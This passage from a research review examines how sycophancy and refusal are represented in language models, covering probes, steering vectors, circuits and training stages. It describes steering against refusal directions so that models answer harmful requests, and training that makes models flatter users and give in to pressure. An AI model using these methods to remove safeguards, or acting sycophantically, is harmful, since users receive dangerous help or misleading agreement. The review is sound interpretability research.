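With several hundred cases, the best result on new questions was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, well below the 0.70 the researchers set in advance as the minimum for a useful direction. The same method perfectly distinguished prompts with pushback from prompts without it, but that was an easy test because the two kinds of prompt contain different text. It doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle signal.

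These results may not contradict those of Genadi and colleagues. In Genadi and colleagues' example, the sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations are identical until the model's second answer, so a probe can separate them only by reading that answer. A probe that reads "My apologies" has detected that the model gave in, but not what caused it to. Aamir and Bin Adil instead read the activations before the second answer began. Alternatively, the signal may be mainly in attention heads, which Aamir and Bin Adil did not test.

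The behaviour of the two small models also counts against a single pull to please.

| Pushback | Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a wrong answer | Llama-3.2-1B gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare doubt ("Are you sure?") | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Everyone else disagrees | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| The user claims expertise | 37.7% | 37.2% |
| The answer upsets the user | 37.7% | 52.4% |

A model with a pull to please the user should give in most readily when the user is upset. Llama did, but for Qwen an emotional appeal was among the least effective kinds of pushback. Compared with bare doubt, the emotional appeal worked better on Llama and worse on Qwen, and both differences were statistically significant.

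### Agreement, praise and opinion

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single mechanism drives two ways of pleasing users, agreeing with them and flattering them. The tests used arithmetic and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 counts as sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who says 6 counts as genuine agreement. Flattery such as "You are brilliant" counts as praise, whether or not the user's claim is right.

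They computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour and steered along it. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change in the targeted behaviour and the largest average change in either of the other two.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B: target | Qwen3-30B: others | Llama-3.1-8B: target | Llama-3.1-8B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
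| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours are separate and that researchers can change each on its own. The main steering test can't establish this for the two kinds of agreement. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. When the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards, genuine agreement was already at its maximum and couldn't rise too. When they steered genuine agreement downwards, sycophantic agreement was already so low that it had almost no room to fall. A single direction for agreeing with the user would therefore have given the same results.

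The geometry has a similar problem. In the early layers the two directions had a cosine of about 0.99, and by layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. Suppose that the model has one signal for agreeing, of length $a$, and a perpendicular signal for whether the claim is true, of length $t$. In a balanced set of examples, genuine agreement then lies along the sum of the two signals and sycophantic agreement along their difference, so the cosine is

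$$\frac{a^2 - t^2}{a^2 + t^2}$$

If the truth signal grows from 7% to 93% of the agreement signal's length as the model works out the answer, the cosine between the two directions falls from 0.99 to 0.07. They would separate even though only one mechanism makes the model agree.

A harder test on common misconceptions partly avoided the problem of limits, since Qwen3-30B already accepted many false claims. On this test, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. This is better evidence that the two are partly separate. However, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering against sycophancy can also suppress correct agreement, even though the activations for the two kinds of agreement were mostly near-perpendicular. Steering cut agreement with well-established facts from 100% to 70%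 when the prompt was neutral in tone, but by only 3% when the prompt was casual and invited agreement.

The evidence on praise is stronger. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer, and steering along it hardly changed whether Qwen3-30B agreed. If a single pull to please produced both praise and agreement, the two should have been more closely linked. Such a pull could still exist upstream and feed two separate mechanisms, because steering one mechanism would not affect the other.

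Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" in general without separating its kinds. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each kind, so adding it changes several behaviours at once. Steering successfully with such a direction is therefore not evidence that sycophancy has a single mechanism.

Models also differ in how far different kinds of agreement share a direction. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on a matter of opinion in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In their conversations, the model first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position, and the user then pushed back. They trained a probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on both.

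| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B (AUROC) | Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, the steering directions for sycophancy about opinions and about facts had a cosine of 0.84, and each direction changed both kinds about equally well. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11. The opinion direction changed Llama's rate of sycophancy about opinions by 59 points, while the fact direction changed it by only 19. Using the two directions separately cut sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction.

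Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, so their probes may partly reflect how each model words a concession. A model that always begins with "You're right" would look more unified than one that concedes facts and opinions in different words. Given the steering results, wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. So Gemma might have something close to one pull to agree, while Llama, the model in many of the refusal studies, seems to have at least two.

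### Whether less sycophancy strengthens refusal

Even if the pull to please the user comes from separate mechanisms, they could together act as the helpful side of the conflict if weakening them made the model refuse more. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested for this effect in three Qwen3.5 base models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

The researchers had each model answer the same requests twice, once sycophantically and once independently. The requests covered seven kinds of conflict, including bad plans, false premises, biased judgments and harmful requests. For each model, the researchers used 1,400 pairs of replies to find the SAE feature whose activity differed most between sycophantic and independent replies. They then steered the models with this feature to confirm that it affected behaviour. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the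 feature turned 128 of 146 independent replies sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic replies independent.

For a lasting change, Wang, Zou and Wu added the feature's direction while they trained the model on sycophantic replies, then removed it before testing. Adding sycophancy during training leaves less of it afterwards, because the added vector does part of the work and the weights have less to learn. They illustrate this with a simple model in which training chooses the amount of sycophancy $s$ that minimizes

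$$p\,(s + \beta - T)^2 + q\,(s - s_0)^2$$

Here $\beta$ is the amount the researchers add, $T$ is the amount the training replies call for, and $s_0$ is the amount at the start. The constants $p$ and $q$ set how strongly training pulls towards the target and how strongly the weights resist change. Adding $\beta$ changes the amount the weights learn by

$$-\frac{p}{p+q}\,\beta$$

With the invented values $p = 3$, $q = 1$, $s_0 = 0$ and $T = 8$, the weights learn 6 when nothing is added, 3 when $\beta = 4$, and 9 when $\beta = -4$.

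The real models behaved in roughly this way at moderate strengths. After ordinary training on sycophantic replies, the largest model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts. Adding the feature during training cut that number to 131, a 62.0% reduction. But refusals of 296 plainly harmful requests rose only from 237 to 242, or 2.1%. They could have risen further, because ordinary sycophancy training had reduced this model's refusals by about 25.

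Refusal did not rise at all in the two smaller models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points and refusal by 7.1. In the 9-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell sharply and refusal fell slightly. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic, but refusal stayed the same in one, rose slightly in another and fell modestly in the third. Random SAE directions sometimes raised refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did.

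This result is the best evidence against a single general drive to please that opposes harmlessness. If such a drive existed, weakening it should have increased refusal and strengthening it should have reduced refusal. The result is more striking because one seventh of the pairs used to find the feature involved harmful requests where the sycophantic reply was to comply, which should have made a link with refusal easier to find.

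Wang, Zou and Wu then added pressure to the same 296 harmful requests by ending each with a few sentences of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment, along with an appeal to answer directly. The table shows how often each model refused. The injected versions here have stronger injections than the ones above.

| Model | Version | Refused direct requests | Refused under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
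| 2B | Before training | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Training with the feature added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | Before training | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Training with the feature added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | Before training | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Ordinary sycophancy training | 80.4% | 64.2% |
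| 35B | Training with the feature added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

Sycophancy training removed 82 of the largest model's refusals under pressure, and adding the feature recovered 78 of them, or about 95%. This gain was almost five times the gain on direct requests. Both trained versions refused 235 requests when asked directly. Under pressure, the version with ordinary training gave harmful help on 54 of these where the version with the feature added gave none, and the reverse never happened. In the 9-billion-parameter model, adding the feature recovered refusals only under pressure.

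These results are consistent with a pull to please that depends on the situation. A plain harmful request contains little information about the user's feelings, but once the user says that a refusal would be a betrayal, pleasing the user conflicts with refusing. The results are also hard to explain with a strict gate that responds only to harm, since the harmful request was the same in both cases. But the added sentences might have weakened the harm signal, and Wang, Zou and Wu did not measure whether the models detected the harm.

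The experiment shows that training can create such a pull, but it doesn't show that ordinary models have one. Before sycophancy training, all three models refused more often under pressure, as if the pleading made the request more suspicious. The pairs used to find the feature included compliance with harmful requests. If the sycophantic training replies did too, the models may have learned only to comply when users plead, without a general pull to please them.

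It is also unclear whether weakening sycophancy caused the recovery. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the stronger injection raised refusal of direct requests by 33.8 points, more than it raised refusal under pressure, although a weaker injection lowered direct refusal. In the largest model, random directions at high strengths could reduce sycophancy as much as the chosen feature, and the researchers report no pressure-test results for random directions. A general disturbance to training might therefore have preserved refusal just as well.

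Every version of the pressure combined an emotional appeal with an instruction to answer directly, and even neutral instructions can make models refuse less. Researchers could separate these effects by adding "Please don't let me down" to one version of the wasp request, "Answer directly" to another and "Use two paragraphs" to a third. Only a pull to please would make the first version reduce refusals more than the other two.

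### Where in training sycophancy arises

The usual explanation for the pull to please users is that developers reward it. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so training on their preferences could teach a model to seek approval. If this were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when preference training begins.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then trained on example replies, and then on pairs of better and worse replies. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer under pushback, agreed with the user's opinions, and validated or protected the user's self-image.

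| Behaviour | Model | Text prediction only | After example replies | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
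| Agrees with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agrees with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Validates the user | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Validates the user | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After training on example replies, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

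The three behaviours also develop differently during training. Models trained on example replies abandoned correct answers less often than models that had only learned to predict text, but validated the user much more. A single pull to please would more likely have moved both behaviours in the same direction, so this is some evidence for separate causes. The evidence is weaker for SmolLM3, because an intermediate training stage had already cut the rate of abandoned answers to 24.5%, and training on example replies then raised it to 53.4%. Models that only predict text may also change their answers partly because they are bad at holding a conversation.

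The 92% figure may understate the importance of preference training. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would still agree with them half the time. If we count only agreement above 50%, OLMo 3 had acquired 68% of its final tendency to agree by the end of training on example replies, not 85%. Most of the remaining increase came from the last stage, which rewards correct answers rather than human approval.

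Yang and colleagues also computed a sycophancy direction in each model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Example replies and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example replies, and in every model the four highest-scoring datasets were all example replies. These scores may partly reflect tone, since the researchers found that high-scoring texts often named individuals and used words such as "glad". They also point out that stronger models wrote many of the example replies. Those models had been through preference training, so human preferences may have shaped the examples indirectly.

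*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also studied OLMo 3 but found a larger role for preference training, the stage at which sycophantic agreement emerged. Training on the preferred replies alone produced less than half of the increase, while six methods that also used the rejected replies all produced at least as large an increase as the original method. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy made little difference. The increase therefore seems to come more from the contrast between better and worse replies than from sycophantic examples. Yang and colleagues also saw OLMo 3 become more sycophantic on all three tests at this stage, by 2 to 4 points, so the two studies disagree mainly about the size of the effect.

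Differences in measurement may explain some of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answer depends both on how far the user's claim moves it and on how strongly it favored the original answer. If the correct answer leads by 4 logits and the user's claim removes 3, the model keeps its answer. If later training cuts the lead to 2, the same claim changes the answer, even though it still removes only 3 logits. The study finds that training after the text-prediction stage changes the size of the lead far more than the effect of the user's claim.

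That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chat training builds a strong drive to please, because such a drive should make the user's claim have more effect. Researchers could study refusal the same way by measuring the logit difference between refusing and complying with the wasp request at each stage of training, with and without the user pleading for help. If pleading changes the difference by the same amount at every stage, while the difference without pleading varies, training has altered the model's readiness to refuse and not the pull to please.

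## Whether steering reveals how the model itself decides

The evidence about pleasing the user, like most of the evidence about refusal, comes from experiments that change a model's activations. If steering along the refusal direction makes a model decline the wasp nest request, the direction can cause a refusal. But a different internal process might produce the refusal when nobody intervenes.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a researcher can read a property from the activations, that a vector can change the model's behaviour, and that the model relies on that vector when no one is steering it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes steering as a causality test for probes. Steering tests the second claim but does not establish the third, because a vector can change behaviour without playing any part in the model's normal decisions.

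### Readable but not steerable

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could detect all five kinds of factual concept in the activations. The model's own output layer, applied at that point, could detect none of them, and steering had no effect. The activations contained the information, but not yet in a form that steering along one direction could use to change the model's output.

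A signal can also be hard to steer because the model uses the same activations for something else. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports this for a type of failure on medical questions. About 88% of the signal that marked the failure overlapped with activity the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. The probe's confidence about a question did not correlate with the effect of steering (−0.002).

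Probes also pick up directions that predict a property but hardly influence later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream influence. This made steering much more effective, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Weak downstream influence may be why the direction that best separated obeying the system prompt from obeying the user worked so poorly for steering.

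### Steerable but not used

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found vectors that changed a model's answers even though the model produced nothing like them itself. They gave a Llama model English words paired with shuffled Spanish translations, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Adding a steering vector at one layer made the model translate again. This had 82% of the effect of copying in the activations from the correctly paired prompt at that layer and every later one.

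But the vector was 26 times as long as the usual difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. At its natural length, its effect fell to about 2%. Copying the correct prompt's activation at that one layer also had almost no effect. A Qwen model that put verbs into the past tense gave similar results, with a vector 77 times the natural length. Shih and colleagues had picked settings where steering worked well, and the models may represent the task in other layers or tokens. Still, a vector can steer a model without resembling the model's own activations.

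Refusal vectors look more natural by this measure. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, controlled refusal by adding or subtracting the difference in means without enlarging it. However, they applied it at every token, although they had measured it at only one.

Shih and colleagues also found a case where a model does use an edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed part of the state stored inside the model without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, so the model was computing with the edited value rather than repeating an answer supplied by the edit.

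If the model really uses a harm signal, raising that signal on the wasp request should make the model less likely to give the steps but more likely to say yes when asked whether the job is dangerous. Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test comes closest to checking this, and the harmfulness direction passed it in the models they tested.

### When a part does more than the whole

Patching can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when a researcher copies only the part of an activation along a unit vector $v$:

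$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v^{\mathsf T}x_A - v^{\mathsf T}x_B)\,v$$

Suppose that a harmful request A has a value of 4 along one direction and a harmless request B has a value of 0, but no later component responds to this direction. A perpendicular direction could change the reply, but it is normally inactive and has a value of 0 for both requests. If a researcher patches A's component along the diagonal between the two directions into B, B ends up with a value of 2 on each. The normally inactive direction now has a value that neither request gives it, and the reply changes. Copying A's whole activation into B would have given values of 4 and 0 and left the reply unchanged.

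Makelov and colleagues found an apparent case in an MLP layer, where a trained direction seemed to carry information about names even though the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They think patches in the residual stream, where most refusal research takes place, are less prone to the problem.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) also recommend comparing a part's effect with that of the whole activation, though they note that other researchers dispute this dormant-pathway explanation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If one part moves the answer by 3 and the whole moves it by 1, the rest must move it by −2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to have a large effect moved the verdict on film reviews about three times as far as the whole activation that contained it. Training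 directions to match the natural effect removed most of the excess.

A larger steering effect therefore doesn't show that a researcher has isolated the model's own signal more cleanly. This matters most for directions trained to produce a steering effect, such as those in Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal cones. Researchers compute a difference-in-means direction without using its steering effect, although they often choose among several candidates by how well each one steers the model.

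### One circuit before the vector and one after it

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether steering refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B acts through the same computation that the unmodified model uses. They treated the model as a network of connections, each carrying the output of one component to a later one, and split the network at the layer where they had found a trait's vector. A reconstruction circuit is a set of connections before that layer that restores the activation's value along the vector. A transmission circuit is a set of connections after that layer that carries the effect of steering into the reply.

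They ranked the connections by an approximate measure of their influence and tested sets of them by mixing activations from a clean run and a corrupted run. If $m$ is the quantity of interest and $C$ is the circuit, the two scores are

$$F = \frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}, \qquad N = \frac{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{only } C \text{ corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

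$F$ measures what the circuit recovers alone, and $N$ measures what the model loses without it. Suppose a refusal score is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. If the score is 4 when only the circuit keeps its clean values, $F$ is (4 + 5)/10, or 90%. If it is −1 when only the circuit has corrupted values, $N$ is (5 + 1)/10, or 60%. The circuit alone nearly restores the clean score, but other connections can partly make up for its loss. If every connection added its own amount to the score, $F$ and $N$ would be equal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful when $F$ reaches 85%.

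For refusal, the model processed a harmful prompt normally in the clean run, and processed the same prompt with the refusal direction removed throughout the model in the corrupted run. A reconstruction circuit of 699 of the 260,956 connections recovered 98.8% of the refusal reading at layer 15, and $N$ was 93.9%. Because both runs used the same harmful prompt, the circuit shows which connections rebuild the reading after it is removed, but not how the model first recognises a harmful request.

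In a separate test, the researchers took the 3,000 highest-ranked connections and gave them their corrupted values. The model's log-odds of refusing fell from 4.943 to −9.734, while three random sets of the same size left the figure between 4.55 and 4.70. The researchers then restored only the reading along the refusal direction at layer 15, which brought the log-odds back to 4.099:

$$\frac{4.099 - (-9.734)}{4.943 - (-9.734)} = 94.2\%$$

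So restoring one number at each prompt token repaired nearly all of the damage. But the researchers had chosen connections that carry the refusal reading and corrupted them with values from a run without the refusal direction. This probably removed mostly the reading itself, so restoring it was likely to work. As they acknowledge, the result doesn't show that natural refusal depends on one direction.

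Dividing the model at layer 15 also allowed a smaller circuit to describe refusal. A circuit of 10,699 connections, built in two stages, kept refusals at 90.6% when only those connections had clean values. A circuit of the same size, found in a single search from input to output, kept them at 51.6%. Because the two stages passed on the complete layer-15 activation, this result suggests that layer 15 is a useful place to divide the model but doesn't show that everything passes through the refusal direction.

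### Steering travels compactly for both traits

Steering against refusal and steering against sycophancy each acted through a small circuit, about 4% of the available later connections (8,000 for refusal and 2,998 for sycophancy). A judge model scored sycophancy from 0 to 100.

| Where steering could act | Refusal rate | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.4% | 80.2 |
| The whole model | 3.1% | 38.7 |
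| Only the transmission circuit | 9.4% | 39.4 |
| Only a random circuit | 98.4% | 79.7 |
| Everywhere except the transmission circuit | 98.4% | 80.0 |
| Everywhere except a random circuit | 7.8% | 37.0 |

Cheng and colleagues had earlier found that 8% to 11% of connections carried most of the effect of refusal steering in three small models. Steering vectors made by three methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through largely the same circuits. Many directions can therefore lead to refusal through shared later components, which weakens the case for counting each direction as a separate mechanism.

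Cheng and colleagues also fixed which tokens each attention head attended to, and this reduced the effect of steering by only about 9%. By contrast, the natural refusals that Frank traced began with a head attending to the sensitive word. A vector added in the middle of the model can skip that step, so even a complete account of how steering works may omit part of how the model normally reaches a refusal.

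### Sycophancy is more than its vector

The computation before the vector was much broader for sycophancy. The study took one vector from the prompt and another from the average activation during the reply. A connected circuit needed 16,451 connections to restore the prompt reading faithfully. The largest circuit tested for the reply reading had 14,656 connections and recovered only 77.1% of that reading.

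In the most informative experiment, which compared natural runs, the model answered the same questions under an instruction to be sycophantic and under an instruction not to be. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a stored normal one. They then copied parts of the layer-20 activation from the non-sycophantic run into the sycophantic run. The last column is calculated from their figures, and a positive value means the model still prefers the sycophantic answer.

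| Part replaced at layer 20 | Share of the natural change removed | Remaining preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.251 |
| Reading along the sycophancy vector | 29.7% | 0.133 |
| Everything except that reading | 48.5% | 0.058 |
| Complete activation | 80.8% | −0.070 |

The vector accounts for less than a third of the change, and removing its contribution leaves the model's average preference on the sycophantic side. The two parts add up to 78.2%, close to the 80.8% for the complete activation, as Tanyel and Ayvaz's approximation would predict. So there is no sign that either part's measured effect is larger than its natural one.

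These results make it hard to treat refusal and sycophancy as a pair of opposing forces, each with a vector that measures its strength. Suppose that a user's pleading adds 10 units to the model's tendency to please, but only 3 of them lie along the sycophancy vector. A researcher who removes those 3 and sees no increase in refusals might conclude that pleasing the user doesn't compete with refusal, although the other 7 units remain. This objection is weaker against Wang, Zou and Wu's training experiment, where sycophantic behaviour itself fell sharply and refusal barely rose.

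The contrast between 94.2% for refusal and 29.7% for sycophancy also overstates how different the traits are, because the figures come from different tests. For refusal, the researchers repaired damage done by removing the vector, while for sycophancy they compared two natural runs. A fairer comparison would copy only the refusal reading from the paper lantern request into the wasp nest request, then copy the complete activation. If the reading alone removed most of the model's reluctance, refusal would be simpler than sycophancy. Because the study never put the two traits in conflict on the same request, it can't show whether the model weighs one against the other.

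### Comparison inputs and outcome measures

The choice of comparison can determine which components seem important. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the two natural instructions, they found 50 connections whose removal cut the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while removing random connections cut it only to 72.0. Yet those 50 recovered only 8.7% of the difference in the sycophancy reading, so a search only for connections behind that reading could easily have missed them.

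Zhang and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 small, where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. One attention head helps by detecting when a name occurs twice. When they corrupted the name with noise, the head appeared to hinder the task on two of their three measures. It did not appear to when they swapped in another name, which keeps the sentence normal. For the wasp request, replacing the nest with a lantern removes both the danger and the insects, so a researcher would want several replacements, including something harmless that stings.

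Outcome measures can mislead in a similar way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that measures with a threshold exaggerate small changes near it and miss large ones elsewhere. Suppose one component lowers the logit difference for refusing from 6 to 1, and another then lowers it from 1 to −1. The model complies only after the second change, so if we measure only the refusal rate, the first component appears to have no effect.

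Even marking answers right or wrong can produce errors. Aamir and Bin Adil marked answers correct if they contained the right name, and so underestimated how often models gave in to pushback by 18 to 24 percentage points. A reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" contains the right answer, Mars, but rejects it. Studies that detect refusals by searching for stock apologies can similarly miss refusals in unusual words.

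### Controls for a causal claim

Researchers should compare a circuit with a random one that has the same number of connections and, if the original forms complete paths from input to output, also forms complete paths. Cheng and colleagues used a harder test, with random circuits twice as large as the real ones, and these still recovered less than 10% of the steering effect. But this comparison can't show that the real circuit is specific to refusal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a trade-off in small models between circuits staying the same across examples of a task and being distinct from the circuits for other tasks. Researchers should therefore also test whether removing the refusal circuit affects how well the model does ordinary tasks.

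Random directions can be too weak a control for steering vectors, although they sometimes matched the refusal gains from the sycophancy feature. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector of equal length. But three vectors built from other real contrasts had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the intended vector would have looked special. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a UK AI Security Institute team found that a vector for where a book sits on a shelf changed another model's behaviour about as much as the intended one.

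When an intervention is strong, researchers also need to check that the text still makes sense. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at normal strengths. Very strong steering almost always shifted their logit differences but often made the replies incoherent or irrelevant.

Damaged text could affect the sycophancy results, because a reply that makes no sense isn't sycophantic. One circuit of 9,776 connections had an $F$ of 17% and an $N$ of 101%. The sycophancy score fell from 82.0 to 27.4 when only this circuit kept its clean values and to 20.4 when only this circuit lost them. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had a judge model score coherence separately, but their main results give only the sycophancy scores, so it is hard to tell how much of either drop comes from damaged text.

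Researchers also have to test their vectors and circuits on requests they didn't use to find them. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided 748 questions for each trait into separate groups for finding the vector, choosing where to apply it, ranking connections, choosing the circuit's size and testing behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, because conversations about the same question are nearly duplicates. They also shuffled the labels to see what score their method would produce when there was nothing to find.

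### Larger models

Steering still seems to work in larger models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris and found a significant effect at every size, up to 72 billion parameters. Steering appeared to work better in larger Qwen3 models when the raw strength was fixed, but that strength amounted to between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, depending on the model. When they scaled the vectors to each model and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, they found no significant trend with model size, although a moderate increase remained possible.

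*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found the opposite for refusal, with steering weakening as the models grew. Wu and colleagues' work suggests caution about that result too, since without a common scale, steering can appear to weaken as easily as to strengthen.

We have less reason to expect the circuits to carry over. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict circuits in larger ones. The predictions worked best between Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and less well across larger gaps in size. But size may not be the main obstacle. Across six models, *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found that the design of a model's attention heads was a better predictor of how concentrated its circuits were than its number of parameters.

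Developers do run steering experiments on frontier models. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua discusses Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. But such an experiment shows that a vector can change a large model's behaviour, which is also the easiest claim to establish in a small model. Researchers don't yet know whether refusal in a frontier model depends on a single reading, or whether sycophancy depends on many. Even models of similar size can differ. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal drew on broad moral content in Llama-3.1-8B but much less in OLMo-3-7B.

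## How written reasoning changes the decision

Most of the models described so far answer at once, so they have to decide how to handle a borderline request by the time they begin the reply. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought. On the wasp nest request, such a model might write that the nest is above the user's front door, then that a ladder in the dark is dangerous, and then that it could suggest waiting for daylight. The two aims would appear in separate sentences, and the model could read both before replying. This seems closer to a literal conflict than a pair of directions in the residual stream, but only if the sentences affect the reply. If the model had already decided while reading the prompt, the chain of thought merely justifies that decision.

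### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the influence of the written reasoning from that of the activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On 100 harmful requests that the model had refused, they steered it against a refusal direction and varied what happened to the reasoning. The direction was a difference in mean activations at the end of the user's instruction.

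| Reasoning | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

For the last row, the researchers gave the unsteered model the reasoning it had written while they were steering it. About half the refusals disappeared, so the text can change the outcome by itself. The other half remained, so something in the activations kept producing refusals despite the text. Yang and colleagues conclude that the refusal depends on both the text and the activations.

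Steering and text also seem to reinforce each other. If they worked independently, combining them would reverse about 68% of refusals (1 − 0.61 × 0.52), but it reversed 94%. It is as if their effects add up, so that two effects too weak to reverse a refusal separately can do so together. The comparison is rough because steering worked better at some layers than others and the paper emphasises the best results.

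Yang and colleagues also argue that the original reasoning reinforces refusal, because removing it raised the success rate of steering from 39% to 70%. But the comparison lacks a control, because they don't report how often the model refuses with neither reasoning nor steering. A model that has learned to reason before every reply might refuse less often without its reasoning even when it isn't steered, in which case part of the increase would not be due to steering.

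Some replies are also hard to classify. One that the paper presents as compliance ends by recommending that the user learn about cyber defence instead. All 100 requests were plainly harmful, so the experiment can't show how text and activations combine when there are good reasons both to comply and to refuse.

### Three directions in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, found three separable directions in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that was trained to reason about safety before replying.

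| Direction | What it tracks | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How harmful the request seems before any reasoning | Behaviour shifts smoothly, but strong steering damages the model's abilities |
| Mismatch | Whether the reasoning fits the prompt | One way, the model complies abruptly; the other way, it doubts its reasoning and goes round in loops |
| Refusal | Whether the model refuses | The model deliberates endlessly |

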